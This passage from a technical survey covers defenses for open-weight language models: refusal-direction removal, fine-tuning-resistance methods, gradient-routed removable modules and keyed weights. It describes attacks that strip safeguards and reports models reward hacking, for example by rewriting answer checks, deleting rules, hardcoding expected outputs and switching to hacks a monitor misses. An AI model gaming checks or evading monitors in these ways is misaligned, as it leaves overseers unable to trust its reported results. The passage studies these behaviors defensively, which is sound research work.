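where $\mu_H$ and $\mu_B$ are the average positions of harmful and harmless requests along the direction, and $s_H^2$ and $s_B^2$ are their variances. With a gap of 5 and variances of 2, $d$ is 6.25. Doubling only the gap raises it to 25, which makes the direction stand out more. Doubling every position also doubles the gap, but it raises the variances to 8, and $d$ stays at 6.25. The answer therefore depends on whether amplification widens the gap more than the scatter around it.

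Unlike amplification, their own defense lowers $d$. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the refusal direction gave a harm score of 0.05 with the defense and 0.80 without it. This suggests amplification could make removal easier if it increases $d$. In standard models, though, the direction is already easy to find. Abu Shairah and colleagues needed only one pair of requests to estimate a direction that raised refusals in Qwen2.5-3B from 89.8 to 99.1 percent.

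Nobody seems to have tried removing a safety component after amplifying it. Perin and colleagues tested their method, LoX, only against fine-tuning. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not try removing the direction they had strengthened, and Brugere and colleagues' comparison of defenses against removal includes neither method. LoX might be harder to undo because it amplifies different directions in each matrix, and removing them all could damage other abilities.

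### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Other safeguards prepare a model for fine-tuning attacks during its training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe two of them. The first, *TAR* (tampering attack resistance), simulates attacks. At each step, it fine-tunes the current model on harmful data, measures how strongly the result prefers harmful answers to refusals, and adjusts the weights from before the attack to reduce that preference. If $a(\theta)$ is what attack $a$ turns the weights $\theta$ into, TAR minimizes

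$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[L_{\text{refuse}}(a(\theta))\big]$$

along with a term that preserves ordinary behavior. $L_{\text{refuse}}$ is low when the attacked model still prefers to refuse.

*SEAM* is a "self-destructive" safeguard, designed so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model. Training uses gradients, which show how to change the weights to reduce an error. SEAM trains the model to make the cosine similarity between $g_H$, the gradient for harmful answers, and $g_B$, the gradient for ordinary ones, as negative as possible. A small training step of size $\eta$ toward harmful answers changes the error on ordinary answers by about $-\eta\, g_H \cdot g_B$. This change is positive when the two gradients point in opposite directions, so learning to give harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

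TAR has held up poorly in broader tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, mostly fine-tuning. For each attack, it searched for the most damaging version that preserved at least 90 percent of the model's score on a knowledge test. Every model reached a harm score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst harm score for the published TAR version of Llama-3-8B was 0.12 lower than the ordinary model's, but the TAR version's accuracy on the knowledge test before any attack was about 18 percent, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary model.

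When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, it lowered the average harm score in one of three models, from 0.85 to 0.79. Against a much weaker attack on that model, a tuned version of TAR lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.22. TAR therefore seems to offer some protection against light fine-tuning. The study did not include LoX or SEAM. Perin and colleagues found that LoX usually still helped against a few stronger forms of fine-tuning. They did not search for the worst case, so a determined attacker may be able to do more harm than their results suggest.

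Kuo and colleagues also found that models protected with TAR or SEAM could still fail against interventions that involve no training.

Conversely, ReFAT and latent adversarial training, which prepare a model for changes to its activations, gave little protection against fine-tuning in Hossain and colleagues' tests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, paired attacks and defenses from before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that defenses built for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another. Resistance to one intervention is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another, so developers have to test each separately.

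A developer could also combine defenses, for example by amplifying the safety component of a model that already has redundant refusal. In the toy example with two alarms of +5, an attack that removes one and weakens the other by 70 percent leaves a total of -0.5, so the model complies. If both alarms start at +10, the same attack leaves +1, so the model refuses. None of these studies tested that combination.

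## Putting the dangerous capability behind the gate

Apart from data filtering, the safeguards described so far leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to control when the model uses it. An attacker who defeats them gains access to that knowledge. The reverse design keeps the dangerous capability out of the ordinary model and puts it in a separate module, which the developer connects only for authorized users, such as a vetted virology laboratory.

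With this design, an attacker who removes the module that holds advanced virology makes the model safer, whereas removing a strengthened refusal direction leaves a dangerous model. Concentrating the capability in one place therefore helps the developer. The design also follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, because the model starts without the ability and somebody has to grant it. If the module is absent, no prompt can switch it on, whereas a familiar name can open the release gate in Claude 3.5 Haiku by mistake.

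### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight, so knowledge of virology ends up mixed with everything else. *Gradient routing* limits which weights each example can change. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes it as a general framework for applying masks during training so that chosen knowledge collects in chosen parameters. In its simplest form, the update to a weight $\theta_j$ from an example with label $c$ is

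$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(c)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $L$ is the error, and $m_j(c)$ is 1 if examples with that label may change the weight and 0 if they may not. Suppose a virology example would ordinarily lower one weight in the main network by 0.3 and one in the module by 0.2. With a mask of 0 on the main network and 1 on the module, only the second change happens. The developer can later delete the module.

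Performance depends heavily on which gradients the method masks. An earlier version masked the gradients of activations rather than weights. By the end of training, the resulting model predicted text only about as well as a model trained on loosely filtered data had after 20 percent of its training.

### Core and auxiliary modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used gradient routing to build a model with several removable subjects. They call the method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer keeps its usual MLP as a *core* and gains a small *auxiliary module* for each restricted subject:

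$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The attention heads and all other shared weights count as part of the core.

Training treats two kinds of text differently:

- On general text, the core is active and learns. In 20 percent of these batches in the main experiment, one randomly chosen module is also active and learns, so that the core works well with or without a module attached.
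- On text about a restricted subject, the core and that subject's module are both active. The module always learns, but the core learns from only half of these batches.

To serve a user, the developer switches on the modules in that user's *capability profile* and sets the rest to zero. With four modules, one trained model supports $2^4 = 16$ possible profiles. Data filtering would need a separate training run for each profile.

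### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure what a model knows about a subject by its *loss*, which is high when the model predicts the subject's text badly. Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so they convert them into training time. They fit a curve to the loss of an ordinary model trained on everything, the baseline, after $s$ steps:

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}, \qquad \text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\text{loss of the model being tested})}{L^{-1}(\text{final loss of the baseline})}$$

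$A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants that fit the curve to the data, and $L^{-1}$ gives the number of steps at which the baseline reached a given loss. For example, suppose the curve is $20\,s^{-1/4}$ and the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, ending with a loss of 2. A model with a loss of 2.5 matches the baseline at step 4,096, so its compute ratio is 0.41. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts the subject as well as the finished baseline.

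A modest difference in prediction can therefore produce a low ratio. In this example, a loss of 2.27 lowers the ratio to 0.60. The ratio also stays well above zero for a model that has never seen a subject, probably because general text teaches much of the language of specialist papers. So a filtered model's ratio is a better standard for removal than zero.

### GRAM compared with data filtering

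The researchers first tested GRAM on children's stories, with four restricted topics. The average ratio was 0.95 on topics whose module was on and 0.77 on topics whose module was off. Separately trained filtered models scored 0.96 and 0.78. On all other topics, GRAM scored 0.94 and the filtered models scored 0.96.

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM roughly matched filtering on removed, retained and general ability, using a fifth of the training compute that filtering needed for five profiles. With the virology module fully on, the ratio for virology was about 0.98. GRAM also performed similarly to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the researchers trained only one model at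 each of the two largest sizes.

When all the training data was labeled, a simpler method did about as well as GRAM. It starts with a model already trained on only general text and trains a small add-on for each subject. GRAM did better when several subjects were turned on at once, because the add-ons generally interfered with each other.

Some restricted knowledge leaks into GRAM's core because the core learns from part of the restricted text. When the researchers increased that part from none to all of the text in the story experiments, the ratio on retained topics rose from 0.88 to 1.04, and the ratio on removed topics rose from 0.69 to 0.89. A developer choosing this setting therefore has to trade cleaner removal against a more capable authorized model.

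### Missing labels

Gradient routing depends on labels, and nobody can label an entire pretraining corpus perfectly. Roland and colleagues therefore hid the labels on half of the data. Filtering has to treat unlabeled text as general text, so its ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85. GRAM let unlabeled text update the core and every module, and its ratio was 0.60, though its general ability was slightly lower (0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering).

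This is surprising, because nothing stopped the core from learning the unlabeled virology. The researchers attribute it to *absorption*. Once labeled examples have made a module good at virology, similar unlabeled examples mostly strengthen the module and leave the core with less to learn. They haven't tested this explanation directly.

The experiment's conditions were also more favorable than they would be in practice. The researchers split the data into labeled and unlabeled halves without regard to how hard each text was to recognize, while a real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of dangerous text. Even when all the data was labeled, the labels applied to whole sources, so any virology in the general web text was labeled as general.

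### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM requires pretraining from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Its method, REX, adds eight new experts to each mixture-of-experts layer, copied from the original experts that receive the most hazardous text relative to general text. Training on hazardous text then updates only the new experts, while training on general text updates only the original ones. REX also trains the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. Finally, the developer removes the new experts and uses RMU, an existing unlearning method, to disrupt any hazardous knowledge that remains.

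The researchers tested three models on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge where guessing scores 25 percent. The table shows one model's results, Qwen3.5's, on the biology version and on MMLU, which measures general knowledge.

| Stage | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts trained and attached | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| New experts removed | 62.9% | 78.6% |
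| New experts removed, then cleanup | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| New experts reattached after cleanup | 80.8% | 80.1% |

Removing the experts alone left much of the knowledge in the model, but reattaching them after the cleanup restored nearly all of it, so the experts and the remaining weights could each supply many of the answers. The experts did hold some specialized knowledge, though. In another model, removing them lowered the biology score from 79.4 to 64.3 percent, while removing equal numbers of random experts left it at about 79 percent.

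### A key held in the weights

Both designs require the developer to withhold some weights from the public. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) release all the weights, but arrange them so that the public model lacks the restricted ability. A secret key lists pairs of attention heads and pairs of neurons to swap between layers. These swaps affect about 5 percent of the weights and turn the public model into one with the restricted ability.

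The developer has to plan for this from the start, because rearranging an ordinary model's weights destroys what it has learned. The developer therefore pretrains the model in both arrangements. The movable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement's errors, so the public arrangement learns to rely on the other weights. The keyed training can run once every 20 steps, which adds about 5 percent to pretraining compute. After pretraining, the developer teaches the restricted ability by changing only the movable weights, with a penalty for any change in the public arrangement's predictions.

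The researchers used harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities. A model with 180 million parameters memorized 400 invented biographies and could recall all of them with the key but none without it. In a larger model, only the keyed arrangement learned Spanish or learned to follow instructions well. An attacker who knew 85 percent of the key recovered almost nothing.

However, the protection depends entirely on keeping the key secret, and if the key leaked, a developer couldn't revoke it for copies people had already downloaded. The sizes of the weights also partly reveal which ones are movable, though not how to rearrange them. El Feghali and colleagues do not prove that a determined search would fail.

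### Relearning by fine-tuning

Removing a capability is of limited use if a little fine-tuning brings it back, as often happens with unlearning methods that change a finished model's weights. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. All three new designs did better, though the tests differ too much to rank them.

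| Design and measure | Before fine-tuning | After | Comparison, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, removed story topics (compute ratio) | 0.77 | 0.86 | Filtering 0.87, ordinary unlearning 0.98 |
| REX, hazardous biology in Qwen3.5 | 32.4% | 63.0% | RMU alone 78.3%, original model 84.0% |
| Key in the weights, unseen biographies | 0% | 0% | Model never taught them 0% |

Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on the removed topics, as an attacker would, but used a small sample. They expect that more data would partly restore the capability even in a filtered model.

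Jin and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed, so an attacker with biology texts could presumably recover more than 63.0 percent. Their headline result is lower, at 42.8 percent, but they got it by fine-tuning the model with the new experts still attached and removing them afterward. A developer can do that before release, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the experts, so 63.0 percent is the better guide to the effect of fine-tuning after release.

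In the test of the keyed model, the attacker had half of the biographies and fine-tuned the public arrangement on them for 100 passes. This revealed nothing about the other half. Because the biographies were unrelated, the test is good at detecting hidden memories but is weaker evidence about a skill such as virology, where learning one part helps with the rest.

### Routing bad conduct into an adapter

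The same approach can remove a habit. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a model a high score, or reward, on its tasks. *Reward hacking* means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Developers can penalize hacks that a monitor detects, but the model may then learn hacks that the monitor misses.

In October 2026, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, proposed using the monitor to choose which weights learn from each attempt. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two small sets of neurons to each layer, a *retain adapter* and a *forget adapter*. If $g_R(\tau)$ and $g_F(\tau)$ are the updates that attempt $\tau$ would ordinarily make to the two adapters, their actual updates are

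$$g_{\text{retain}} = \sum_{\text{unflagged}} g_R(\tau), \qquad g_{\text{forget}} = \sum_{\text{unflagged}} g_F(\tau) + 2\sum_{\text{flagged}} g_F(\tau)$$

up to a constant. Attempts that the monitor flags change only the forget adapter, and the factor of 2 makes up for the missing update to the other one. The reward stays the same, so the model gains nothing by evading the monitor. The developer deletes the forget adapter after training. To make sure that the retain adapter works alone, the researchers also train it by itself on *anchor* tasks.

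The experiment used Qwen3-8B and an arithmetic game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model also returned the code that checked its answer, so it could cheat by making the check always pass, deleting the rule that it must use each number once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every hack that made the check always pass, but none of the other two kinds.

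With no intervention, the model rewrote the check on most attempts. With a penalty, it stopped rewriting the check and instead deleted the rule on about 26 percent of attempts. A developer relying on the monitor might have concluded that this model never cheated. With GRAFT, the model hacked on up to 38 percent of attempts before the researchers removed the forget adapter and on 1.6 percent afterward, compared with 4.7 percent before reinforcement learning. The share of problems it solved honestly was also about 16 percentage points higher than at the start. When both adapters learned from every attempt, removing one left a hack rate of about 22 percent, so most of the improvement came from the routing.

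The forget adapter seems to have learned a fairly general habit of cheating. On programming problems it hadn't trained on, the model with both adapters hacked 39.6 percent of the time, often by writing the expected answers into its code, a method that hadn't been possible in the arithmetic game. Removing the forget adapter lowered this to 9.9 percent, close to the starting model's 11.5 percent.

### Hacks the monitor misses

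GRAFT's protection against undetected hacks is indirect, because those hacks still update the retain adapter. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why it can work anyway. A model that already earns a high reward through detected hacks is under little training pressure to discover others. The forget adapter may also make undetected hacks likely enough that they cause only small updates, or it may absorb those updates, as GRAM's modules seem to absorb unlabeled text. The evidence for the last two explanations is limited.

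The protection can fail if the detected hacks don't teach the forget adapter enough about the undetected ones. The researchers also trained a model with 135 million parameters on six toy tasks. In several of them, the model earned extra reward for using words such as "actually" and "indeed", only some of which the monitor detected. GRAFT reduced hacking more than the other methods in the main tests. But when the researchers swapped the detected and undetected words in an addition task, the trained model hacked about 60 percent of the time.

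GRAFT can also reduce performance, because the forget adapter learns from honest attempts too, and deleting it discards that learning. In one version of a sorting task, the model hacked so consistently that it produced no honest attempts to learn from, and a penalty worked slightly better than GRAFT.

In a larger experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and the researchers labeled only a fifth of those hacks. The GRAFT model never cheated on 99 new tasks when the prompt told it to. With the same prompt, the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on roughly 30 percent of the tasks. Without that prompt, most methods led to little cheating, and the differences between them were unclear. The researchers trained only one model with each method.

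### A missing capability is not caution

Removing the cheating adapter left a model that tried to solve the task, because the rest of its training had taught it to. When knowledge is removed, the model may write something else in its place. Roland and colleagues gave their story model an opening in which a boy hears a whirring sound outside his home. With the module for alien stories on, the boy found a small, glowing alien, but with it off, he saw tiny robots working in the fields. The second story is just as fluent and gives no sign that the model lacks anything.

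A model without its virology module might answer a dangerous question the same way, with confident but wrong instructions. That is usually safer than correct instructions, but a student with an innocent question would get wrong answers too. A developer would want to add something like Haiku's "can't answer" default, but nobody yet knows whether GRAM's separation would survive the post-training this requires. Anthropic, which worked on GRAM with the research company AE Studio, hasn't used it in a production model and isn't sure it ever will.

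Dangerous knowledge also overlaps with useful knowledge. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, 57 to 75 percent of the drop in the general-knowledge test score came from ten biology and health subjects that make up 15 percent of the test. One model scored 68.2 percent on those subjects, compared with 85.8 percent with the unlearning step alone. A model may also infer some of the missing knowledge, as Li and colleagues' small models did by reversing safe facts about compounds.

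The developer also has to name each dangerous subject in advance, and the gate won't cover any subject left off the list. Many harmful requests take no special knowledge to fulfill. A model with every gated module removed could still write a threatening letter, so the developer would need another way to make it refuse.
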